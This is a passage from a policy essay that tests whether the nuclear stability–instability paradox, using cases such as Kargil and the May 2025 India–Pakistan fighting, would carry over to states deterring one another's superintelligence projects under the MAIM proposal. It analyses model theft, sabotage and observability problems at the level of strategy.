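Of the two countries, only the Soviet Union had a secure nuclear arsenal. China had exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but it had few weapons and no missile that could reach Moscow, and a Soviet first strike might have destroyed most of its nuclear force. On the red-line reading of the paradox, this weakness should have made China especially careful. Its leaders may have thought that a limited clash would stay limited, but it came close to escalating.

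The timing of conflict between the Soviet Union and China is weaker evidence for the paradox than it appears. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, find little conflict between them from 1949, when the Soviet Union acquired the bomb, to 1964, when China did, and much more afterward. But the two countries were allies for most of the earlier period, and the alliance had broken down by the early 1960s over ideology and Soviet policy toward the West. Their relations would have worsened whether or not China built a bomb. Bailo and Goldsmith add that conflict subsided after two decades, although both countries still had nuclear weapons.

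### Kargil in 1999

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following winter, Pakistani soldiers, whom their government passed off as Kashmiri militants, crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain posts above the Indian town of Kargil. From there they could shell the main road to India's northern positions. India discovered them in May 1999 and fought for about two months to drive them out. Pakistan withdrew the soldiers who remained in July, after its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, met President Clinton in Washington. India counts 527 of its soldiers dead, and Pakistan lost at least several hundred.

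India brought in artillery and its air force but forbade its troops and pilots to cross the Line of Control, even though this made the fighting harder and led to more Indian deaths. Pakistan kept its air force out of the battle.

Most writers treat Kargil as the clearest case of nuclear weapons encouraging a smaller war, whether they favor the usual form of the paradox or Kapur's reversal of it. The sequence of events suggests a link, but India and Pakistan had already fought over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, and Pakistani officers had considered operations around Kargil since India occupied the nearby Siachen Glacier in 1984. *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, published in War on the Rocks, takes the opposing view.

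The reasons for India's restraint are just as hard to establish. V. P. Malik, India's army chief during the war, told Kapur that the government stayed behind the line mainly to win international support. Šumit Ganguly does not believe that world opinion could have held India back, because the Indian public was angry and an election was coming. He infers that the government feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, also considers nuclear deterrence the most compelling explanation for the absence of a full-scale war. Bailo and Goldsmith think the evidence cannot settle the dispute. On Pakistan's motives, Kapur quotes former prime minister Benazir Bhutto as saying that Islamabad saw its nuclear capability as a deterrent to war with India, but Bailo and Goldsmith point out that this belief is not evidence that nuclear weapons encouraged Pakistan to attack.

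Nuclear weapons probably helped keep the Kargil conflict small. Whether they also helped start it depends on what a few Pakistani generals were thinking in the winter of 1998–99, which the surviving statements do not clearly show.

### Four days in May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist spot near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any part in the attack. On May 7, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir that it said belonged to terrorist groups. Two were deep in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. India had not struck that far inside it since 1971. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft the same day, possibly as many as four. The two countries then attacked each other with drones, missiles and artillery until a ceasefire on May 10. By the Stimson Center's count, the fighting killed fewer than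 200 people.

At first both countries tried to keep the conflict limited. India avoided Pakistani military targets on May 7, and a spokesperson called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory". Both governments made fewer nuclear threats than in many earlier crises. No piloted aircraft is known to have entered the other side's airspace, though the Stimson Center attributes this to respect for air defenses, which is not the same as restraint. Other limits did not last. NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* describes an Indian drone attack on Pakistani radars on May 8, followed by strikes on air defenses. India then hit Nur Khan, an air base near Pakistan's capital.

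For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former diplomats and officers from the two countries. McClafferty concludes that both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and thought they could control escalation, so they took greater risks with conventional weapons. This is unusually direct evidence for the red-line reading because it concerns what people believed, which counts and dates cannot show. However, the interviews took place after the crisis had ended without disaster, when it was easy to think it had been under control, and the people who chose the targets may have been less confident.

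India's responses to attacks it blames on Pakistan have become steadily more forceful. South Asian Voices (2025) lists a large mobilization in 2001, a raid across the Line of Control in 2016 and an airstrike on undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019. Both countries' nuclear arsenals grew and became harder to destroy over the same years, so the paradox would predict this trend. But India also bought better weapons. In 2025 it could hit targets across much of Pakistan without risking a pilot over enemy territory, and some of the systems the two countries used had not been in their arsenals in 2019. A government that can punish its neighbor at less risk to its own forces may do so more often, whatever the nuclear balance.

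Countries can be wrong to assume that a war will stay conventional. In May 2025, India struck Pakistan's Nur Khan air base, which is just over a mile from the headquarters responsible for the country's nuclear planning. The political scientist Christopher Clary warned in BusinessWorld that the strike may have looked more dangerous to Pakistan than India intended. He thought neither country should conclude from the conflict that it could fight safely below the nuclear level.

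### Counting conflicts

Several political scientists have used statistics to try to settle whether pairs of nuclear powers have fewer wars and more small conflicts than other pairs of countries. They usually use the Militarized Interstate Dispute dataset, which records threats, displays and uses of force between states, and treat each pair of countries in each year as one observation.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that when two states both had nuclear weapons, the odds of war between them dropped steeply, but they took more risks in low-intensity disputes. Rauchhaus took this as support for the stability–instability paradox. Disputes and wars were both more likely when only one of the two states had nuclear weapons.

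Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, redid the analysis with different statistical methods and accounted for how often each pair of states had fought before. Both results disappeared. Pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and they did not have significantly more or less low-level conflict. Pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons did have more low-level conflict. Bell and Miller think this is because states expand their interests after they acquire the bomb, not because the bomb protects them while they attack stronger conventional powers.

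Part of the disagreement comes from how few pairs of nuclear states there are. Bell and Miller note that earlier work implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other states. That number is not credible, because statistical models produce estimates like it when one category contains no wars. The best-fitting odds of war are then zero, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and the software stops at a very large but arbitrary figure.

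A rough calculation shows that an absence of wars between nuclear-armed states would prove little about whether nuclear weapons prevent war. Bailo and Goldsmith count 1,115 yearly observations from 1954 to 2010 of pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons. If the average pair of countries goes to war once in 10,000 yearly observations, nuclear pairs would have had an 89 percent chance of fighting no wars in the whole period, even with no effect from nuclear weapons. A single war would have put their rate at about nine times the average.

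By the usual definition, a war must cause at least 1,000 battle deaths, and some sources put Kargil just above that line. Miller explains in *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets* that the standard dataset treats Kargil as the end of a single confrontation that began in 1993, and reaches a total of about 1,000 only by adding up deaths from years of skirmishes. The fighting in 1999 may account for as few as 352 of them. A researcher who uses only the summary of each confrontation would put Kargil in the same category as the Iran–Iraq War, which killed hundreds of thousands of people.

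The choice of comparison matters even more. Bailo and Goldsmith gave every pair of states a score for each year, from 0 for no militarized dispute up to 6.

| Pairs of states, 1954–2010 | Number of pairs | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has nuclear weapons | 13,813 | 0.01 |
| One has nuclear weapons | 1,627 | 0.04 |
| Both have nuclear weapons | 44 | 0.25 |

Nuclear pairs appear 25 times as prone to conflict as non-nuclear pairs, but most non-nuclear pairs are countries like Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about. Conflict is also unevenly spread among the nuclear pairs. Twenty-five of the 44 had none, while India and Pakistan averaged 3.54. By these figures, India and Pakistan account for about 2 percent of the nuclear observations but more than a quarter of the conflict. Five pairs account for roughly 85 percent of it: India and Pakistan, the United States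 and China, the United States and the Soviet Union, the United States and Pakistan, and the Soviet Union and China.

All of those pairs except the United States and Pakistan were serious rivals, and in some of them the rivalry led to the weapons. Pakistan began its program in earnest after India defeated it in 1971, and India's followed its defeat by China in 1962 and China's first nuclear test two years later. A simple comparison will therefore find that nuclear states often fight each other, even if the weapons have no effect on conflict. Bell and Miller controlled for past conflict, which helps, but a few measures of past disputes can only partly capture the hostility between two governments.

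Bailo and Goldsmith tried to get around this with a method called synthetic control. They built an artificial India–Pakistan pair out of other rivalries, weighted so that its record of conflict matched the real one as closely as possible before 1990, the year from which they count Pakistan as a nuclear power. Egypt and Israel made up 57 percent of it and Greece and Turkey 32 percent, with small contributions from two Latin American pairs. After 1990, conflict between the real India and Pakistan jumped, while the level of conflict in the artificial pair stayed about the same.

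Bailo and Goldsmith ran the same test on two other rivalries and found no such effect. Conflict between China and India did not rise above the artificial pair's level after India acquired nuclear weapons in 1988. More than 20 soldiers died when the two countries' troops fought on the border in 2020, but neither side used firearms. Conflict between North Korea and the United States after 2006 was lower than the method predicted, though only four years of data were available to them for that period. North Korea resembles Pakistan in being the weaker side with more at stake, so a theory like Kapur's would predict more conflict there.

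Even the India–Pakistan result is open to question. Egypt and Israel, which make up more than half of the artificial pair, had already settled their main dispute with a peace treaty in 1979. An insurgency also broke out in Kashmir in 1989, after a 1987 state election that many Kashmiris believed the authorities had rigged. Pakistan armed the insurgents, and perhaps its nuclear weapons made it bolder, but the uprising would have given it an opportunity even without them. The conflict score also gives the same weight to every war with more than 1,000 deaths, so Kargil and the tense years around it score higher than the wars of 1965 and 1971, which killed far more soldiers.

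Kroenig and Trager compared nuclear pairs with each other instead of with the rest of the world, and they report more conventional conflict where the nuclear balance was more stable. This comparison is closer to what Snyder claimed, but it leaves even fewer cases. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalyzed Bell and Miller's data and found that nuclear states' tendency to start more disputes was not robust once the analysis allowed for differences between pairs. A deterrent effect did hold up, as other states were less likely to start disputes with nuclear powers.

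Early and Asal (2018), in *Nuclear weapons, existential threats, and the stability-instability paradox*, object that such studies treat all nuclear states alike, although few of them could destroy another country completely. They argue that the ability to threaten a rival's existence affects how willing the two are to use force against each other, and they propose an index of that ability in a separate article. The distinction is a problem for the usual form of the paradox. China in 1969 and Pakistan in 1999 could have killed a great many people, but neither could have annihilated its enemy. The United States and the Soviet Union could annihilate each other from about the mid-1960s, and they are not known to have fought each other after that on the scale of the air war over Korea.

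In the newest test, *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that earlier studies gave mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict. This may be part of the explanation. When they added a measure of indirect conflict, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to fight this way. A podcast about their research, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, gives proxy warfare, help to foreign security forces, covert action and cyber operations as examples. On this view, the superpowers fought more through third parties once they could destroy each other. It is still hard to tell how much of this is due to nuclear weapons, because nuclear powers tend to be large states with interests and clients in many regions, and such states supported opposite sides in foreign wars long before they had nuclear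 weapons.

### What one can carry over to another technology

Careful researchers have studied much the same nuclear history and found either more low-level conflict or no measurable change, so the record gives no number that could be applied to a new kind of deterrence. There is better evidence that nuclear weapons affect how rivals fight than that they make rivals fight more. Governments that feared escalation used proxies and secret forces, and often stopped at lines the other side could recognize, such as the Yalu River or the Line of Control. Rivals who deterred each other with some other threat would probably look for similar methods.

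The record also suggests two tests for a licensing effect, meaning extra lower-level rivalry that occurs because both sides trust the top-level threat to prevent escalation. The rivalry should increase after both sides come to believe in the threat, and by more than their other quarrels and new capabilities can explain. The Kargil conflict passes the first test but may not pass the second. The Korean War fits the first test poorly, because the fighting began before the Soviet Union could reliably strike the United States.

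The United States and China can already retaliate against each other with nuclear weapons, so any encouragement that nuclear deterrence gives to spying, sabotage and proxy conflict is part of their relationship now. A threat against AI projects could be responsible only for an increase beyond that, and a general rise in hostility would not be enough to show that the threat had caused one.

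## The argument applied to AI, premise by premise

Few writers have connected the stability–instability paradox with AI, and none of them seems to have worked out what it would mean for superintelligence. Johnson discusses the paradox at the greatest length, but in his scenarios AI guides the weapons in a fight over Taiwan while nuclear weapons deter the larger war. He expects AI to make fighting faster and more complex, which would leave people with less control over it. That is a reason to fear small conflicts more, but we can't infer from it what would happen if states deterred one another from building a certain kind of AI.

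An essay from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point lists the paradox among Cold War ideas that could help officials think about AI and stability, but doesn't apply it. An early online critique of MAIM mentions the paradox in half a sentence. The argument below therefore has no single author and combines the reasoning of Snyder and Jervis with the MAIM proposal.

### Five premises

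1. Each rival believes that the others would stop it if it made a bid for dominance.
2. Each can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary competition in AI.
3. Lesser hostile acts, such as stealing a model, are distinct from the threat that deters a bid, and they do not change who could win one.
4. Lesser acts therefore carry less risk of disaster than they would without that threat.
5. The rivals have reasons to commit such acts.

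If all five are true, AI deterrence should lead to more lower-level rivalry.

The fourth premise is meant to follow from the first three. Suppose two countries each fear that the other is months away from superintelligence, and neither thinks it could stop the other. If one learns that the other has stolen its best model, it may conclude that the theft will decide the race and attack the thief's datacenters at once. Now suppose both are confident they could disable any project that went too far. The theft still does damage, but the victim has time to think and can choose a modest response. The thief knows this, so it has less to fear. In this argument, fear of a sudden bid for dominance takes the place of fear of a disarming first strike in the nuclear argument.

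| | Nuclear deterrence | AI deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Deterred act | All-out attack | A bid for dominance through superintelligence |
| Threatened response | Nuclear retaliation after the attack | Sabotage of the project before it succeeds |
| Who suffers | The attacker's whole population | Mainly the project and its owners; on the higher rungs, people who live nearby or share its power supply |
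| What lies below | Conventional and proxy wars, border raids, spying | Theft of models, hacking, minor sabotage, export controls, competition for researchers |

The nuclear and AI cases differ in a way that weakens the argument. A border war can escalate into all-out nuclear war, so a threat that deters nuclear war also limits how far a border war can go. But a dispute over a stolen model does not escalate into a bid for superintelligence, which is a research project that somebody has to plan and fund. The dispute could escalate into an exchange of maiming attacks or an ordinary war, and MAIM does not directly deter either. MAIM could make theft safer only indirectly, by making both governments less afraid.

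The table also shows why the third premise is doubtful. Sabotage appears both as the threatened response and among the lesser acts, and espionage, which rivals practice anyway, is the first rung of the escalation ladder in "Superintelligence Strategy". The second premise depends on what governments can detect. In 1949, paper filters on American and British weather planes caught traces of the first Soviet atomic test. According to the Modern War Institute essay, anything similar is unlikely to reveal a superintelligence, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the same objection to MAIM.

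### Would rivals believe the threat?

One argument for the first premise comes from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which starts from two assumptions made by Americans who want the United States to build superintelligence first. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If so, China and Russia also understand it and would see an American project as a threat to their survival.

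Katzke and Futerman find only three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war with another great power. Its rivals might not have grasped the stakes, but in that case they are not racing, and the state has no need to race either. It might hide the project, but the project's energy use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might expect to win, which implies a race too close for anyone to slow down for safety. The conclusion depends on assumptions that they adopt for the sake of argument and do not defend.

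In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney assigns probabilities to a similar chain of reasoning. He assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China is making threats.

| Claim | Delaney's probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research | Even a superintelligence might fail to disable all of China's nuclear weapons |
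| If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months | 60% | China could not trust an American promise to respect its sovereignty | China may fear retaliation, or expect to keep up by stealing models |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Washington may think China is bluffing, or carry on in hardened datacenters |

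Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about a 25 percent chance that threats or attacks of this kind will hold back American AI development. The three estimates are one analyst's judgments, and the product is sensitive to them. It would be 51 percent if each claim were put at 80 percent, and 12.5 percent if each were put at 50.

Delaney's figure may understate how well deterrence works. His second claim is true only if attacks take place and cause a delay. If the United States found the threat so convincing that it never raced, China would have nothing to attack, and the claim would be false even though deterrence had succeeded. Delaney recognizes that the claims affect one another. If American leaders expected China to attack and expected to give in afterward, their best choice might be not to race, or at least not visibly.

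Delaney's figure is also an estimate of what will happen, whereas the first premise is about what governments believe, and a threat can deter without being certain. His first two numbers imply a 42 percent chance that China carries out damaging attacks. Alexander George's formula for deterrence, p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, gives a rough idea of whether that chance would be enough to deter the United States. With p at 0.42, the costs to the United States must exceed about 1.4 times the benefit of superintelligence. If that benefit is dominance over every other country, losing some datacenters would hardly cost that much, so the threat would have to include something worse, such as a serious risk of war.

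Governments may not currently believe the threat. According to Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, most reports on Chinese official thinking agree that experts there do not see a moment of grave disadvantage approaching, and that they regard AI as a gradual contest in which using the technology matters as much as having the best model. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. Rendall et al. find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if the rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

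If Rendall and colleagues are right, belief in the threat might form late and quickly, in the middle of a crisis. That belief could still stop a bid for dominance, but it would not have encouraged the earlier years of theft and hacking, because the thieves could not have relied on a threat that nobody yet took seriously.

### The dispute over credibility

In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research organization RAND, published one of the first replies to the MAIM proposal. In his later essay, Mazarr sums up their main objection by saying that the threat "just isn't credible". AI development in each country depends on hundreds of sites, and neither country could hit so many targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to block the attack.

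Their other objection would apply even if the attack were sure to work. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as writing that a state that halts its AI program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. Either way, the state has no superintelligence, and the sabotaged state is worse off only by the money it has spent. But a state that continues wins if the sabotage fails, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

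In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state's rivals could begin with mild interference and signal that they would go further. They could reserve the harshest measures for the most dangerous methods, such as fully automated AI research, which would give the racing state a reason to choose safer ones. The racing state would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it kept racing, its intentions would be clear, and other governments could justify a stronger response. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state expecting all this would race.

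This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a policy, but it does little to support the first premise of the paradox. If one country keeps racing while others keep damaging its project, the worst contest is already under way. Neither side can then dismiss a theft as minor on the grounds that nobody will bid for dominance.

Some evidence suggests that attacks would delay AI projects without stopping them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. Developers can also restore a sabotaged model from the last good copy. David Abecassis, who wrote the essay, saw delays of this kind in two tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept making progress,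 but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen hacking, spying or even military strikes halt AI development. He calls the sample limited, and players may be bolder than real officials because they are in no physical danger.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of attack. Mazarr is referring to physical strikes when he mentions hundreds of targets, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to rely mainly on cyberattacks. A cyberattack might reach many sites at once, but it is easier to recover from than a missile strike. So both sides could be partly right, and a government might think its rivals could slow a bid for dominance but doubt that they could prevent one.

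Nuclear weapons create a further difficulty. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* notes that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance than nuclear war, and the United States could strengthen this fear by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. Nuclear deterrence would then protect a bid for dominance, and the first premise would fail because the threat of nuclear retaliation would outweigh the threat of sabotage.

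Governments could also weaken the threat of sabotage by making their AI industries harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes this as a way to deter conflict over AI. Mazarr's similar alternative to MAIM would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and disperse, conceal and defend their own.

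MAIM would be weaker in such a world, but the paradox might apply better. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike, and that MAIM reverses this logic by relying on attacks against vulnerable projects for stability. A country whose AI industry could survive an attack would have less reason to panic over a small one, much as a country with hidden submarines has less reason to panic over a border clash. Its rivals could then hack and steal with less fear of an extreme reaction. But sabotage might still become rarer because it would achieve less.

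### Would lesser acts be safer?

The one-line model used earlier for nuclear rivals can test the fourth premise. A state provokes its rival if

g − c − eL > 0

Let the provocation be the theft of a model. Keep the gain, g, at 8 and the cost of ordinary retaliation, c, at 2. L is now the loss from an exchange of maiming attacks, which might wreck datacenters and cost a country a year or two of progress. That is far milder than a nuclear war, so put it at 30 instead of 300. But escalation is more likely. A government that would never start a nuclear war over a stolen model might well spoil a training run in return. If e, the chance of escalation, is 0.3, the result is

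8 − 2 − (0.3 × 30) = −3

and the state holds back. Compared with the earlier example of large, secure nuclear arsenals, the loss is only a tenth as great, but it is 30 times as likely. The expected loss therefore rises from 3 to 9. The theft would be worth committing only if the chance of escalation fell below one in five.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a tension between the first premise and the fourth. A mild threat is more credible because a government is more willing to carry it out, so a thief cannot count on the government not to use it. Nuclear retaliation is so disproportionate to a border raid or a stolen document that a state can attempt either without much fear of it. The escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend gives a state a proportionate response to almost anything its rival does, so MAIM may leave much less room for such acts.

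A clear ladder might also have the opposite effect. If both governments understood that a theft would bring only another theft, e might fall to 0.1. The expected loss would then be 3, and the state would go ahead. Schelling and Halperin made a similar point about agreements to keep local wars from spreading. Making the rules of sabotage clearer could therefore prevent large conflicts over AI and encourage small ones.

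L also varies from state to state, because a country without a leading AI project has little for rivals to attack. Suppose such a country would lose only 5 in an exchange of attacks. With e still at 0.3, the expected loss is 1.5, and theft is worth +4.5. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Russia may also have less to lose by stealing from them. But its thefts would not be evidence for the paradox if it would have stolen just as much without MAIM.

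### Reasons for lower-level rivalry

The fifth premise is the easiest to accept. Stealing a model can save a country a great deal of research, and a country that is behind has an obvious motive to slow the leader down. According to MIRI, neither the United States nor China is content with its position. China wants to match or surpass the United States in science and technology, and the United States sees AI as a way to defend its values against a rising China.

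AI deterrence could strengthen or weaken these motives. Two countries that had given up on winning outright might care more about smaller advantages, such as a better coding model or a larger share of the world's AI business. But a stolen model would be worth less to a state that could no longer use it to pursue dominance. So g might rise or fall, and deterrence theory does not predict which.

The fifth premise would be just as true without MAIM, which is a problem for the argument. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it are what intelligence agencies and military hackers are for, "even in low-stakes situations". They say this to show that governments could enforce MAIM, but it also suggests that governments do not need the reassurance of MAIM before they spy on each other's AI companies. Delaney likewise describes cyberattacks as already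 normal, unlike missile strikes on civilian AI projects.

### What an AI threat would add to nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons may already provide the protection against escalation that lower-level rivalry needs. Katzke and Futerman argue that an adversary considering an attack on an American superintelligence project would have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation, but might judge that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war, since both sides would want to avoid a nuclear one. Such an attack could use hackers, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons. They add that an adversary with a non-nuclear option could be more likely to attack, because a non-nuclear attack would seem less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation. They cite a war game about a race to build powerful AI in which the states that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

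Here nuclear deterrence would allow maiming attacks, which is close to the red-line reading of the paradox. The attacks would be enforcement, meaning hostile acts to detect or stop a bid for dominance. But if a nuclear stalemate could keep a missile strike on a datacenter from escalating, it should also be able to keep the theft of a model from escalating, since the theft is a much smaller injury.

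An AI threat could still encourage theft if it removed a danger that nuclear deterrence leaves in place. The most obvious such danger comes from fear of a bid for dominance. A country that thinks a rival's superintelligence is about to nullify its nuclear deterrent might treat a theft as the final provocation. The model can represent this with two expected losses, one from nuclear war and one from maiming attacks. As before, g is 8 and c is 2, so a theft is worth 6 before subtracting either loss.

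| Situation | Expected nuclear loss | Expected loss from maiming attacks | Value of the theft | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little fear of a bid; no AI threat | 0.01 × 300 = 3 | 0 | +3 | Steals |
| Little fear of a bid; AI threat added | 0.01 × 300 = 3 | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | −6 | Holds back |
| Great fear of a bid; no AI threat | 0.03 × 300 = 9 | 0 | −3 | Holds back |
| AI threat calms the fear and rarely answers thefts | 0.01 × 300 = 3 | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 | +1.5 | Steals |

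In the top two rows, the AI threat discourages theft because it gives the victim a new way to respond and does not make nuclear war less likely. In the bottom two rows, it produces a licensing effect because it lowers the expected nuclear loss by 6 and adds an expected loss of only 1.5. This effect requires that fear of a bid was holding the state back, that the threat relieves that fear, and that victims of theft seldom respond by maiming a project.

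Mazarr's account of Chinese thinking suggests that the United States and China are now closer to the first row than to the third. If so, fear of a sudden bid is not restraining them much, and a threat that removed that fear would do little to embolden them. As AI improves, fear might make the two governments more careful about provoking each other, and a working system of deterrence might then make them less careful again. In that case, the licensing effect would appear as theft that continued at its usual rate when one would have expected it to fall, rather than as a sudden rise.

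### How to recognize a licensing effect

Evidence that the paradox applies would have to show more lower-level rivalry than there would be if the same countries had the same nuclear weapons, AI systems and quarrels but did not expect anyone to stop a bid for dominance. Comparing the present with a quieter past would be misleading, because more valuable models and better hacking tools would lead to more theft under any strategy.

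MAIM could lead to more hostile acts even if it didn't make states feel safer committing them. States that meant to stop a bid for dominance would need to watch their rivals closely, which would mean more spying on AI companies, and they might test ways of damaging datacenters in advance. Those acts would be a drawback of MAIM, but they would not show that anyone felt safer. The covert sabotage in the exercises that MIRI describes is ambiguous in the same way. Low-level attacks went on steadily while neither side was destroyed, which looks like the paradox, but the players may just have been trying to slow each other down.

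A theft of AI research would support the paradox only if the thief went ahead because it trusted MAIM to keep the victim's response small. Theft can have other causes. Katzke and Futerman describe stealing a rival's research as an alternative to attacking the rival, because a country that can copy the leader's models need not fear falling far behind. They think this puts an American project in a bind, since rivals will keep pace if their spies can get in and may turn to force if they can't. A state that steals to avoid falling behind is acting out of fear, and it might steal less if it trusted MAIM to protect it.

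The kind of information stolen may indicate the thief's purpose. Details of a training run's size and progress are useful for detecting a bid, while the weights of a finished commercial model are more useful for competing. An increase in thefts of information useful for competing would also be evidence if it came soon after both governments had accepted the threat and was larger than any increase between countries that MAIM did not cover. The most direct evidence would be records of officials weighing the risk, like the interviews McClafferty conducted after the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan.

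Researchers could also run the same tabletop exercise many times, telling only half the groups that each side can stop the other's bid for superintelligence. If those groups stole and hacked more than the others, and said they did not expect it to escalate, that would be some evidence of a licensing effect. The exercise would show how the players reasoned, but not how a government with real cities and datacenters would behave.

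Scholars of nuclear weapons can argue about what changed after a country's first test, but no such before-and-after comparison is possible yet for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues consider MAIM to be in force already because AI projects are so vulnerable. But that vulnerability could make rivals feel safe engaging in lower-level conflict only if they knew about it and expected each other to act on it, and there is little sign so far that they do.

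## Where the line lies and which acts fall below it

For the paradox to apply to AI, states must be able to recognize a bid for dominance, and lesser hostile acts must be separate from the threat that deters such a bid. Cold War strategists could largely take the nuclear versions of these premises for granted. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and arming rebels in Afghanistan was not a step toward destroying Moscow. AI progress includes no such event, and breaking into a rival's AI lab is both a lesser hostile act and one of the steps states would take under MAIM to stop a bid for dominance.

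### Watching a rival's progress

Even after weather planes collected fallout from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, some senior American officials refused to believe that their monopoly was over until they saw further intelligence, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The essay predicts that people will recognize a superintelligence only gradually, especially if it does not resemble a human mind.

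The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in his essay for AI Frontiers that governments would often misjudge each other's AI projects. Chips, computing power and datacenters are the easiest things to monitor, but better algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it, and that they would have many projects to watch, since at least a dozen American labs are working on the most advanced models. A government that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread false reports that it was behind.

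Such mistakes could mean overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud-computing service. In another, they miss a powerful new model design and do nothing.

False alarms would be especially common if real bids were rare. Suppose that one large AI project in fifty is a bid for dominance, and that an intelligence agency recognizes nine bids out of ten but also mistakes one ordinary project in ten for a bid. Out of 1,000 projects, it would correctly flag 18 of the 20 bids and wrongly flag 98 of the other 980. About five in six of its alarms would be false, even though it judged 90 percent of the projects correctly. These numbers are invented, and a real agency would check its findings before anyone acted on them.

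The most important systems may also be the hardest to observe. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The most common reason was that selling such a system would help competitors catch up. The sample was small and not random, but if these researchers are right, a foreign government will learn little about a project from its public products.

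Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, so two governments may reach very different conclusions about which is stronger, and each might enter a confrontation expecting to win. One of them might also overestimate what its own systems could do because it had not yet discovered a cyberattack on them.

### A gradual approach to superintelligence

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time will be the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which she means a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she calls this period the "pre-AGI zone". Governments will know that something important is coming, but not how far their rivals have progressed, what those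 rivals intend, or what they would not tolerate. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps concludes that faster development might be safer, provided governments and companies could track one another's test results and use of computing power. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed is the danger, because hurried competitors neglect safety and security. They also disagree about how long the uncertain period will last. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to the truth, governments have little time to agree on what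 they would treat as a bid.

Mazarr doubts that there will be a clear threshold. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive unevenly, so that a country might be far ahead in some fields and level with its rivals in others. Even a brilliant discovery would take time to test and manufacture. No single advance would therefore give one country absolute power over the rest, and there would be no obvious moment to attack.

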